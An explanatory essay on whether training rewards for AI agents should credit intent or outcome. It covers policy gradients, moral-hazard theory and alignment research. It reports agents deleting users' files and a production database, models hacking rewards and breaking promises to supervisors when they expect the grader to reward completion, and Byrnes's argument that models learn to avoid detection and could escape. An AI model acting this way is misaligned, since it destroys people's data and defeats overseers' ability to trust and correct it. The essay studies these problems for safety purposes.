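# Rewarding Intent or Outcome When Training AI Systems to Behave Safely

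## What it means to reward intent instead of outcome

Rewarding intent means basing part of a model's training score on whether it appears to have aimed at safe behaviour, regardless of what its actions caused. The more familiar practice is to score the outcome, such as whether code passes its tests or an answer matches the reference. The two methods give different scores when a model tries to act safely but causes harm, or when it causes no harm despite bad intent or inattention. The choice has become more pressing as companies let models work as "agents" that run commands, edit files and send messages, because an agent can destroy something before anyone has checked what it is doing.

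People disagree about whether training should give credit for a good aim when the outcome is bad, whether anyone can measure a model's aim well enough to score it, and whether a model rewarded this way will develop good aims or only learn to appear to have them.

An imaginary case shows the difference. A company's server is nearly full, and an employee tells an agent to free disk space. The largest item is a folder of old customer records. A careful version of the agent checks the backup log, finds a complete copy listed from the night before, asks the employee for permission to delete the folder, and deletes it once the employee agrees. But the backup program had crashed halfway and logged the copy as complete anyway, so the records are lost. A careless version deletes a similar folder on a different server without checking the log or asking anybody. That folder's backup happens to be sound,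 so the company loses nothing.

### How training changes a model

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns probabilities to what could come next. Training changes the weights to make some continuations more probable and others less.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example responses and train the model to imitate them, without scoring the model's own attempts. For the disk-space agent, they might write sessions in which an agent reads the log, asks, and then deletes. The developers decide what good behaviour looks like when they choose the examples, and they can include a sensible decision that ended badly as easily as one that ended well.

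Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service for customers that the company is winding down, describes the cycle as "sample, grade, update". The model produces several responses to the same prompt, a grader gives each one a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model learns from the differences in score. OpenAI warns that the method cannot improve a model's performance on a task if the model never succeeds at it.

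In OpenAI's description, an expert grades the result, and the algorithm then reinforces the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action) that led to the higher-scored responses. Suppose the careless agent's reasoning was "backups are usually fine, skip the check". Nothing broke and the score was good, so that reasoning becomes more likely next time. The guide tells customers to make their tasks "guess-proof" because a lucky guess can earn reward for an incorrect line of reasoning. Deleting files on a server with sound backups is far from guess-proof, since an agent that skips the check can still score well.

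A grader may be a person, a program or another model. OpenAI's *Graders*, the companion guide, lists what an automated grader receives: the model's output text, its tool calls (the commands it issued to other software), and material from the developer such as a reference answer. The list doesn't include the chain of thought. The simplest grader compares two strings and returns 0 or 1. Others measure similarity, run code or ask a second model for a score, and a developer can give partial credit or combine grades by formula. A grader for the disk-space task could measure the free space, compare the surviving records with a master copy and check the commands, but none of that contains the agent's reason for deleting the folder.

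Every such score is a stand-in for what the developer wants. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes the ground truth reward, which would define the intended objective exactly, from the proxy reward that developers use because the exact one is hard to specify. Because the two differ, a model can get a high score without doing what the developer wanted, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI suggests looking for it by comparing graders, because a model that has hacked its grader will score well with that grader and poorly with human experts.

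Developers also choose whether to score the final result or the individual steps. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) defines both options on a small task in which a model writes out a path through a network of points. Under the outcome reward, the model earns 1 if it reaches the target by an entirely valid path, and 0 otherwise. Under the process reward, it earns 1 for reaching the target and loses 1 for any step between two unlinked points, with no check on the path as a whole. A process reward for the disk-space agent might give it credit for opening the log, but this would reward its conduct, which is only evidence of its intent.

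### The four cases

Suppose the outcome reward is 1 if the agent frees the space and the company keeps its data, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that a second, imaginary grader that never makes mistakes gives 1 if the agent pursues a good aim with due care, and 0 otherwise.

| Aim and care | Outcome | In the disk-space example | Outcome reward | Credit for intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Agent checks and asks; the backup is sound | 1 | 1 |
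| Good | Bad (a sincere failure) | Agent checks and asks; the log is wrong and the records are gone | 0 | 1 |
| Bad | Good (a lucky success) | Agent deletes unchecked; the backup is sound | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | Bad | Agent deletes unchecked; no backup exists | 0 | 0 |

The two scores differ only for the sincere failure and the lucky success. A developer can combine them in a weighted average. If intent counts for a share *w* of the total and outcome for 1 − *w*, a sincere failure gets *w* and a lucky success gets 1 − *w*, so the sincere failure scores higher only when intent makes up more than half the total. Taking the lower of the two scores instead gives the lucky success no reward, but the sincere failure gets none either. Rewarding sincere failures and withholding reward from lucky successes are therefore separate decisions, and a developer can coherently want one without the other.

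Outcome rewards can also teach an agent to be careful, to the extent that the training tasks include ones where care changes the result. Common reinforcement learning methods compare each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent checks the log before deleting in some attempts and not in others. Every attempt earns 1 on the server with a sound backup and 0 on the server with the false log, so checking gains the agent nothing on either. Checking does earn more on a server where the log correctly shows that no backup exists, because the careful agent spares the folder and finds space elsewhere. A developer who can build plenty of tasks like this last one has less need to reward intent.

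The case of the false log also supports outcome rewards. An agent that opened the backup itself and tried to restore a file from it would have found the fault and scored 1, so the outcome reward encourages that better habit. A reward for intent would have given the careful agent full credit even though it checked only the log.

### Aim, care, effort, skill and luck

In everyday speech, "good intentions" covers aim, care, effort and competence. The aim is what the agent is trying to achieve, here more free space with the records preserved. Care is the precaution it takes against harm it does not want, such as reading the log and asking. The careless agent may have had the same aim as the careful one but skipped the care, which is why the table puts the two under one heading. Effort is the amount of work the agent does, which can all be wasted if, for example, it runs forty commands and writes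 pages about file sizes but never looks for a backup. Competence is knowing enough to turn aim and care into results, for instance knowing that backup programs sometimes log a success for a job that crashed.

Bad luck and lack of skill look alike because in both cases the agent meant well but lost the records. One test is whether a skilled agent with the same information and time would also have lost the records. If nobody could have inspected the backup, the careful agent was unlucky. If a single command would have listed the backup's contents and the agent did not know that command, it lacked skill, which further training can fix.

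Real incidents are rarely so easy to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, explained the deletions in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) on his blog. He said that, most commonly, the user had granted full access without a sandbox (an isolated area that limits what an agent's commands can touch). The model tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder. Then it "makes an honest mistake", in Sottiaux's words, and deletes the personal folder instead. "Honest" describes only the model's aim, and confusing two directories just before a deletion is a failure of care or skill, hardly bad luck. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files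 when given full access*, OpenAI's documentation already described the model as capable of taking destructive actions instead of asking the user, which is a question of care.

The careful agent's predicament is also realistic. In 2026 an agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, with no confirmation step. The company's owner, Crane, said in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* that the agent had found a connection, unrelated to its task, that gave it the authority to delete, and that the latest backups were lost too because they were on the same storage volume as the database. Crane had not known the backups were stored there, so if the agent had asked him whether backups existed, he might well have said yes in good faith.

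### Three meanings of an intent score

A grader can't score intent directly, so it has to score evidence of intent. Proposals described as rewarding intent differ a good deal in which evidence they use.

The easiest evidence to collect is the model's stated reasons, in its chain of thought or in its message to the user. A careful agent would get credit for writing "I confirmed the backup before deleting," but a careless agent can write the same sentence without checking. A grader that also receives the list of commands can catch that lie, but it cannot tell when an agent that did open the log misstates why.

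A grader can instead judge whether deleting the records was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time, such as a log entry recording a complete backup or a yes from the employee. The careful agent then scores well and the careless one badly, even though only the careful agent's deletion caused a loss. This method is appealing because it needs no access to the agent's motives, but it therefore measures care and judgement much more than aim. An agent that wanted the records destroyed, and opened the log only to cover itself, would take the same steps and get the same score.

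Developers already score conduct of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) notes that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data, and that earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt such commands when they encountered a user's edits. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to reinforcement learning that made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model if it did not revert them. The model would have earned the same reward whether it left the edits alone out of regard for the user or because it never noticed them.

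The third kind of evidence is the model's internal states, the numerical activity inside it while it works. A probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, might detect whether the agent was treating the log as a safeguard or as an alibi. Rewards based on this kind of evidence are rare. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Steven Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, and he puts almost every reward function in the literature in this category. He objects that under such a reward, a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. Judging the agent's decision from its commands would still be behaviorist in his sense, but reading its internal activity would not.

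### Why sincerity is not enough

The idea that an AI system's aim deserves separate attention owes much to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) called an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible but may still misunderstand an instruction or miss a side effect. If the assistant goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned because it is trying to do what H wants. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned assistant also decides whether to ask H a question by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the narrower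 label "intent alignment" for the same property.

By this definition, the careful disk-space agent is aligned even though records were lost. But Christiano's definition describes a property of an AI system, and someone could accept it while believing that outcome rewards are the best way to produce such a system. He also called the definition "extremely imprecise", because it is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI. He argued that it would be a mistake to equate a system's motives with the objective that shaped it, since evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but that is not what motivates them. Likewise, training a model on a score for good intent does not by itself determine what the model is trying to do.

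*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets a stricter standard, requiring the agent to understand its user's intentions and "robustly achieve" them. The careful agent doesn't meet this standard, and the company whose records it deleted would probably prefer the stricter one. Safety requires reliability because an agent with good intentions can still delete data its user needs. It also requires good intentions because nobody can test an agent in every situation, and an agent with a bad aim may behave well wherever it expects someone to check.

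*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding anything short of success can make a model less reliable. The researchers scored visible results rather than intent, and added a third result, the "fallback", in which a model stops, undoes its changes or hands the task over. They gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount *c* in between for a fallback. A model that would succeed with probability *p* earns an average reward of *p* by trying, so falling back earns more only when *p* is below *c*. In ordinary training *c* is zero, so trying is never worse than stopping, however unlikely success is. With *c* above zero, the disk-space agent could earn some reward for reporting that it cannot verify the backup and has deleted nothing.

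The scheme was fragile in training. Arora and colleagues tested it in a maze with a distant goal and an easily reached safe square. With *c* set at 0.4, under two standard methods, the model learned within a few updates to go to the safe square every time and stopped solving mazes. They tried other values with one of those methods. At 0.1 the model almost never used the fallback, and at every value they tested from 0.3 upwards it again chose the fallback every time. They traced this to the updates, which shrink towards zero as a model settles on a single result, so a model that always chooses the fallback keeps choosing it. They revised the training objective to prevent the updates from vanishing. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting of the revised objective cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points compared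 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Credit for intent likewise rewards failed attempts, and a model could drift in the same way towards whatever earns the credit most easily. Intent is also harder to verify than success in the maze, because a grader can check whether an agent reached the safe square but has to infer whether it meant well.

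## Theoretical arguments about what a reward reinforces

Whether a score for intent teaches a model good intent depends on what the score does to the weights. Most reinforcement learning of language models uses some version of the policy-gradient method, which in its simplest form makes this change after each attempt:

change in weights = *a* × (*R* − *b*) × ∇ log *P*(*y*)

Here *y* is everything the model wrote during the attempt, and *P*(*y*) is the probability the model gave to writing it. The gradient, ∇ log *P*(*y*), is the direction of weight change that raises log *P*(*y*) fastest. *R* is the score, and *a* is a small number that sets the step size. The baseline, *b*, is usually the average score of several attempts at the same task, so only an attempt that beats the average becomes more likely.

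A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and log *P*(*y*) is the sum of the log-probabilities of all of them, in both the reasoning and the commands. Every token's gradient in an attempt therefore gets the same multiplier, *R* − *b*. Suppose four attempts at the disk-space task score 1, 1, 1 and 0, so that the baseline is 0.75. In a successful attempt, the multiplier is +0.25 for both the sentence "backups are usually fine" and the command that deletes the folder. In the failed attempt, it is −0.75 for every token. The rule doesn't account for which sentence led to the result. It separates useful reasoning from idle reasoning only over many attempts, because a sentence that doesn't affect the result gains about as much as it loses.

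### Bad luck and the number of trials

A sincere failure makes careful reasoning less likely, at least for one update. That looks unjust, much as it would be unjust to fire a careful surgeon over a death nobody could have prevented. But a training run contains many attempts, and what the model learns depends on their average. In the simplest case, a single adjustable number sets the odds that the agent checks the log before deleting. If *p* is the probability of checking, the average update to that number is proportional to

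*p*(1 − *p*) × (average score when it checks − average score when it does not)

The baseline and luck both cancel out in expectation, so an outcome reward favours careful conduct if it goes better on average, even if many careful attempts end badly.

Because of luck, it still takes many attempts for outcomes to show which conduct is safer. Suppose careful conduct causes harm in 2% of attempts and careless conduct in 10%. After *n* attempts of each, the expected gap between the two harm rates is 8 percentage points, and its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the measured gap) is √((0.02 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90)/*n*). The gap equals two standard errors when *n* is about 70. At that point, the careful attempts would show the lower harm rate about 97 times in 100. If the harm rates are 0.01% and 0.1%, reaching the same point takes about 5,400 attempts of each.

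The number of accidents is similar in the two cases, roughly eight in the first and six in the second. But the number of uneventful attempts between accidents grows, and these do not train the model to be careful. At the 0.1% rate, more than 99% of groups of eight careless attempts would contain no accident. If all eight attempts in such a group also free the space, every score equals the baseline and the weights do not change.

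Rewarding intent makes most of those attempts unnecessary. A grader that recognised care without error could tell the careful habit from the careless one in a single comparison. Even a grader that credits 90% of careful attempts and wrongly credits 30% of careless ones would need only four attempts of each to meet the same standard. But a grader's errors are more dangerous than bad luck because they don't cancel out over many attempts. If it gives full credit for reading the log when the agent should have restored a file, it makes that mistake every time, and the model learns to read the log instead. If careless attempts come to contain the wording that earns credit, the 30% rises towards 90% and the advantage disappears. Incentive theory can model this kind of gaming. Training on more servers with broken backups would also reduce the number of attempts needed, because careless conduct would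 cause harm more often, say 10% of the time instead of 0.1%.

More trials do not help when the outcome measure is wrong. Suppose the grader for the disk-space task measures free space but does not check the records. Careless deletion then scores 1 whether or not the records survive, while an agent that stops to ask for permission may run out of time and score 0. Or suppose a programming test contains an error, so that a correct program always fails and a program that copies the expected answers passes. The correct program is a sincere failure caused by the test rather than by bad luck, so more attempts would only entrench the copying. Credit for intent corrects the bias in such cases, but so does repairing the test, which is simpler when the developer knows which test is broken.

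One argument against giving credit for good intent is that it weakens the pressure to correct failures caused by lack of skill. Suppose an agent makes eight careful attempts at a task, and two fail because it did not use the command that lists a backup's contents. Under a pure outcome reward, the multipliers (each score minus the average) are +0.25 for the successes and −0.75 for the failures. If intent makes up 60% of the score, the successes earn 1, the failures earn 0.6, and the average is 0.9. The multipliers shrink to +0.1 and −0.3, so the pressure to learn the command falls to 40% of what it was.

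The sincere failures gained little from the credit for intent, since they still score below average. All eight attempts earned the same 0.6 for intent, which raised the baseline by 0.6 and cancelled the credit. The multipliers are smaller only because the outcome has less weight. Some methods, including the usual form of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also divide by the spread of scores within the group. That would undo this reduction and leave the credit with no effect. Credit for intent can favour good aims only where attempts at the same task earn different amounts of it. A more generous rule that gave full marks to any careful attempt would give all eight the same score, and the model would learn nothing from the two failures.

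### Turner and Pope on what reward strengthens

Outcome rewards have more trouble distinguishing attempts that differ only in their reasons. If one agent checks the log as a safeguard and another does so to give itself an alibi, and both score 1, the rule gives both lines of reasoning the same positive multiplier.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) based a general view of training on this sort of mechanism, and credited conversations with Quintin Pope for the view. Turner argued that reward only strengthens the thoughts and decisions that the learning algorithm treats as responsible for it, so an agent trained on reward need not come to want reward, as many people assume it will. In his example, a person eats pizza with friends. The thoughts that led to the first bite were mostly about the friends and the nearby shop, so those thoughts grow stronger. A person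 who had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be would grow more interested in reward itself. Turner proposed calling reward a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" suggests a prize.

He applied the same reasoning to an AI whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen its routines for spotting rubbish and picking it up. The AI might later work out what the button does, but no thought about the button has ever led to a reward, so it has no particular reason to seize control of it. Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies the reward, such as clean floors.

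His argument partly supports both sides, although his essay is not about rewarding intent. Labeling a reward "for good intent" does not make it produce good intent. If the agent was thinking "a reviewer will want to see this" before it opened the log, the reward strengthens that thought. By the same logic, an outcome reward can strengthen a sincere concern for the records if the agent had that concern when it succeeded. Supporters of rewarding intent can reply that a grader that sees the agent's reasons could at least withhold reward from the bad ones. Azarbal and colleagues have since tested in training whether the reasons matter when the actions are the same. Either way, much depends on what the model is already inclined to think when reinforcement learning begins.

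Turner's account has limits, some of which he acknowledged. He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations before it. In November 2022 he edited the essay to withdraw this as a claim about reinforcement learning in general, and in a later note he limited the essay to policy-gradient methods. He was not certain that English sentences about pizza describe what happens to a network's weights. He also had not analysed what changes when the agent starts out as a pretrained language model. This matters because a language model has already read about graders and rewards, so thoughts about the grader can occur in its first attempts, and reward can strengthen them like any other thoughts.

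There is now some evidence that this happens. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To change that belief, they fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other swapped the two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by using a restricted tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

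The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might mistake that result for evidence of good intent.

Højmark and colleagues point out that training may be unable to remove this disposition. A reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly behaves like a model that shares the developer's aims, so it earns the same *R* and the update favors neither. One weakness of the experiment is that both sets of documents pushed the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its previous level. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in general. The gap between the late checkpoint's two copies is too wide for that side effect to explain,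 but the experiment covers only a single training run.

The result does not refute Turner, who defines a "reward optimizer" more strictly, as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. In a summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* for OpenAI's alignment blog, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, much like the grooves Turner described, without reasoning about reward.

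### Byrnes on learning not to get caught

Byrnes makes a more pessimistic argument about "behaviorist" rewards, which ignore what the model is thinking. A model learns to follow a rule from reward only if it sometimes breaks the rule and is penalized. Because no grader catches every breach, "follow the rules" fits most of the rewards over a long training run, while "follow the rules unless I can get away with it" fits all of them. Byrnes expects the second motive to win and to spread from trivial cases to serious ones. The model would go from not mentioning a borderline problem to covering its tracks, and eventually to behaving well in the laboratory while looking for a chance to copy itself out.

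The argument assumes that the model can tell when it will be caught. Suppose a breach earns a reward of 0.2 if the grader misses it and −1 if the grader catches it, and the grader catches 95% of breaches. A model that cannot predict detection averages −0.94 per breach and learns to avoid breaches, but one that can identify the 5% that go undetected earns 0.2 for each and learns to commit those. The danger should therefore grow as the model becomes more capable, even if the grader stays equally good.

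Honeypots are planted opportunities to misbehave that developers secretly monitor. Byrnes thinks they are useful as a check but will not fix this problem, because they will not change what an AI wants. He gives the example of a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been caught and harshly punished each time. Then a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting to take the prisoners to a country that will not send them back. If punishment had removed his wish to escape, he would stay in his cell until the police arrived. Anyone would expect him to leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but did not stop him wanting to escape.

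The example is persuasive about people, but it assumes that the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him. A model early in training may have no settled wish to break the rules, and a penalty changes the weights that would produce one. Byrnes in effect answers that undetected breaches create the wish. His argument therefore depends on how many breaches go undetected in training and how much reward they earn, which the prison example cannot show.

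Byrnes applies the argument mainly to a future AI that learns roughly as the human brain does. He extends it to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, which he does not think is true of today's models. He agrees that training on human ratings has not produced chatbots that want to launch coups. He is more worried about reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, which he notes has already produced models that lie and cheat.

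His alternative is a reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes takes human compassion as the model. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that would destroy a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out. The thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself, so the penalty does not depend on anyone detecting the act.

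It is less obvious why such a feeling doesn't fade when nothing bad follows. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes illustrates the problem with a spider. If an animal's brain penalised only the sight of a spider, the animal would learn to avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. The brain needs to penalise the belief that a spider is near, even when the animal sees none. For compassion, he suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings while those people are physically present and stops updating that recogniser while they are away. People therefore don't learn from a friend's absence that cheating the friend is fine.

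By analogy, developers might train a probe for deceit only on cases where they know the truth, then hold it fixed and use its output as part of the reward. Byrnes does not offer a finished design. He considers rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts necessary if developers use reinforcement learning at all, but not sufficient. A reward for curiosity, for example, also depends on an agent's inner state, and he thinks it makes alignment harder.

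### Replies to Byrnes

The most hopeful reply is that the system may learn the simpler rule. "Follow the rules" is shorter than the same rule with an exception attached, and learning systems often favour simple patterns. Byrnes answers that existing systems learn exceptions easily, as when a game-playing program learns to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* he also doubts that "don't mislead people" is simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects the learner to pick up the rule about not getting caught first, because the other person's annoyance is what the learner sees. He allows that simplicity could break a tie when the rewards contain no evidence for one rule over the other. A developer who keeps rewarded breaches very rare comes closer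 to that tie, though the argument includes no figure for how rare they must be.

Graders may also improve alongside the model. Byrnes cites Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about reinforcement learning on a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent". Byrnes objected that AI assistants helping the grader would still miss some breaches. A commenter on his essay replied that the assistants only need to be good enough that the model in training cannot systematically exploit them. The commenter also complained that Byrnes assumed the scheming AI would have flawless abilities while its overseers would have flawed ones.

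Byrnes conceded part of this and rewrote the passage to grant that capable assistants might keep a model from sliding far down the slope. But he said his claim was about what the AI would do if it were certain of escaping notice. He compared the AI to a small child who enjoys climbing hills and play structures and would therefore love to go to outer space. It is easy to keep the child from reaching space, but preventing the wish would require never letting the child climb anything. The two are partly talking about different goals. A grader that the model cannot exploit may be enough for a developer whose agents always work under supervision, but it gives no assurance about how an agent would behave on a server that nobody watches.

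Another point made in the same discussion was that each reward covers actions over a limited period, so training should encourage secret power-seeking only if it brings a benefit within that period. Byrnes accepts that this limits the damage for current language models, but he does not expect it to hold for an AI that plans as people do. He gives the example of his ten-year-old, who has a career plan for the next thirty years, longer than any reward in the child's life could have covered.

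The objection that seems hardest to answer is to the thought-reading proposal itself. Another commenter observed that "follow rules unless you can get away with it" also describes a reward that uses an imperfect reader of thoughts, because a model can get away with faking the internal signature of sincerity. The policy-gradient rule supports this: once a probe's reading forms part of *R*, training strengthens whatever raises the reading, whether that is a change in the model's aim or a change in how the model represents it. Byrnes partly agreed. The commenter still thought such rewards would improve on purely behavioural ones. This is plausible, since a model would have to deceive an observer of its actions and a reader of its internal activity at the same time, but theory alone is not enough to determine how much harder that is.

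### Choosing which motive a bad reward strengthens

*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumes that some rewards will reinforce the wrong behaviour whatever developers do. When a flawed test rewards cheating, training will strengthen some motive for the cheating. The paper proposes giving the model a fairly harmless motive in advance, so that training strengthens that one instead of a desire to deceive or gain power. The motive is named after the channel that lets floodwater past a dam without destroying the dam.

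Redwood Research suggests giving the model a desire to score well on its current task, under whatever scoring rule the developer describes. This is like a student wanting their work to meet the marking scheme, rather than wanting a high grade entered in the teacher's book. Developers should be able to satisfy the desire with few resources. The model should also believe what developers tell it about scoring and keep the same motives throughout deployment. It should care only about the current task, because an interest in future scores would give it a reason to plan ahead and gather influence.

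Developers would instil a desire for the maximum score before reinforcement learning, for example by fine-tuning on documents that describe this motive. During training, a model that could not pass a faulty test honestly would reason that it wants the maximum score and exploit the test. After training, the developers would tell it that it gets the maximum score whatever it does. The model would then have nothing to gain from cheating, so it should act on its other motives, attempting the task honestly and admitting if it fails.

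This scheme keeps the outcome reward despite its faults and adds no reward for good intent. Instead, it tries to influence which reasons are present when the model is rewarded. On Turner's account, those reasons affect what the reward reinforces. Inoculation prompting, an existing technique, works similarly. The training prompt permits exploiting the test, so the model can exploit it without learning to disobey. Redwood Research worries that a model may gradually stop attending to such a prompt, since it earns the same reward by exploiting every test regardless of the prompt, and hopes that a motive instilled beforehand will last longer.

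This approach works only if the model still has good motives once its wish for a high score is satisfied, and Redwood's researchers say they do not know whether it will. Score-seeking alone is enough to earn full reward, so it might crowd out the other motives. It might also undermine later safety training, because a score-seeking model would behave well during that training for the sake of the score. Some cheating may be habit, with no motive that a promise could satisfy. A model that learned its skills in pursuit of a score might also use them less well when the score no longer matters.

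A first test by the same group, *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"*, gave mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on documents about a fictional AI with the spillway motive, then on 200 worked examples in which that AI cheats for the score and explains why. Next, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems. They had put an error into one test for each problem so that a correct solution never earned the reward, and they showed the model all the tests so that it could copy the expected answers. After this training, they told the model that its score was already at the maximum and gave it new problems. It cheated about 10% of the time.

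Without the 200 examples, the rate was about 100%, so the documents alone did not lower it. The best general inoculation prompt left it at about 50%, and a prompt that named the exact form of cheating brought it to about 0%. The comparison gives the spillway an advantage, because the models with inoculation prompts received no preparatory fine-tuning. The worked examples also showed the same kind of cheating that the flawed tests later rewarded, and a developer who knew that kind in advance could usually detect and penalise it. The model also had not fully acquired the intended motive. Before the researchers promised it the maximum score, it cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have scored just as well. The researchers note that not training the model at all would have been best in this setting, because every training task was flawed.

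Under the proposal, developers would also make score-seeking acceptable, which critics of reward-seeking would regard as the problem itself. Anders Cairns Woodruff, its main author, prefers this to teaching a model to play along with training to protect its good values, because a model that learns to protect its values might protect bad ones. He adds, more tentatively, that a model that mainly wants reward has a reason not to risk losing it by attempting a takeover. But the approach works only while developers can satisfy the model more easily than it could satisfy itself, and Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* accepts that satisfying such preferences will not keep AI safe at every level of capability.

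Redwood's researchers also considered two ways of scoring the model's apparent attitude, and had doubts about both. Developers could promise the maximum score only for harmless behaviour, but the model might then try to make its actions look harmless. Developers could also use a second model to reward reasoning that openly mentions the score, but the researchers expected little from this because "it might just produce performative reasoning".

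## Incentive theory on paying for effort or for results

Employers have long faced a version of this problem, which economists call moral hazard. An employer can see what a worker produces but often not how hard or carefully the worker tried, and luck also affects the product. A fixed wage gives a selfish worker no reason to try. Paying for results provides a reason, but it also makes the worker's income depend on luck. A risk-averse worker, who prefers a steady income to an uncertain one with the same average, will want extra money for bearing that risk. An employer who could watch every action could avoid this trade-off by paying a steady wage for the right action and penalising any other.

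Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when adding an imperfect sign of effort to a contract improves on paying for results alone. In his model, the worker privately chooses how much effort to make, luck also affects the result, and both the worker and the employer see the result. Roughly, the best contract sets each bonus or penalty in proportion to how strongly the result suggests that the worker did or did not make the expected effort. Holmström proved that when both sides also see a second signal, such as a supervisor's note, a contract that uses it can make both better off if and only if the signal contains information about effort that the result does not. The signal can be very noisy, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes this principle as widely believed to be the most robust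 result in the study of moral hazard.

Holmström gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. The machine can also break down because of a part he does not control. If the employer can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when the fault lay outside his control, even if the machine ran for the same time. The same reasoning applies to excusing farm workers when a natural disaster destroys the crop. In effect, the worker gets credit for a sincere failure, and this follows from the two sides' interests without any appeal to fairness.

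The principle also applies to the disk-space agent. Suppose, as before, that careful conduct causes harm in 2% of attempts and careless conduct in 10%, and that a grader credits 90% of careful attempts and 30% of careless ones. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the outcome, the two signals together give this evidence:

| Outcome | Grader's view | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | What the evidence favours |
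|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Credit | 88.2% | 27% | Care, by 3.3 to 1 |
| Harm | Credit | 1.8% | 3% | Carelessness, by 1.7 to 1 |
| No harm | No credit | 9.8% | 63% | Carelessness, by 6.4 to 1 |
| Harm | No credit | 0.2% | 7% | Carelessness, by 35 to 1 |

Harm alone favours carelessness by 5 to 1. If the grader credits the system with care, the ratio falls to 1.7 to 1, which justifies a much milder penalty for an apparent sincere failure, but not full marks. The case for marking down lucky successes is stronger, because a harmless outcome alone only slightly favours care, and the combined evidence clearly favours carelessness if the grader saw no care.

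Holmström noted that an employer can save money by collecting the extra signal only after bad results, or at random. A developer who reads the agent's commands only after a loss will miss successes that came from luck, so random checks are better for finding them.

### Which assumptions hold for a model

Holmström assumed a risk-averse worker because moral hazard has a simple solution when the worker does not mind risk. The worker pays the employer a fixed fee, keeps the whole result, and so chooses the right effort without being monitored. Harris and Raviv (1979) accordingly found no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral worker.

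A model in training has no wage and no aversion to risk. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the average update depends on the average score, so an even chance of 0 or 1 counts the same as a certain 0.5. The 1979 argument for monitoring, taken literally, does not apply to a model. A signal of care is still useful because it reduces the number of training attempts needed, from about 70 to four in the earlier comparison. The fixed-fee solution also requires the worker to receive the true result, but a training score only approximates what the developer wants.

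A contract changes what is worth doing for the worker without changing the worker's tastes, so a worker who dislikes checking backups will probably stop if the bonus for it stops. Training changes the model's dispositions, which persist after deployment, when nobody is scoring it. This makes rewarding intent more attractive if it produces real care, because the developer need not keep rewarding it, but a habit of looking careful would persist too.

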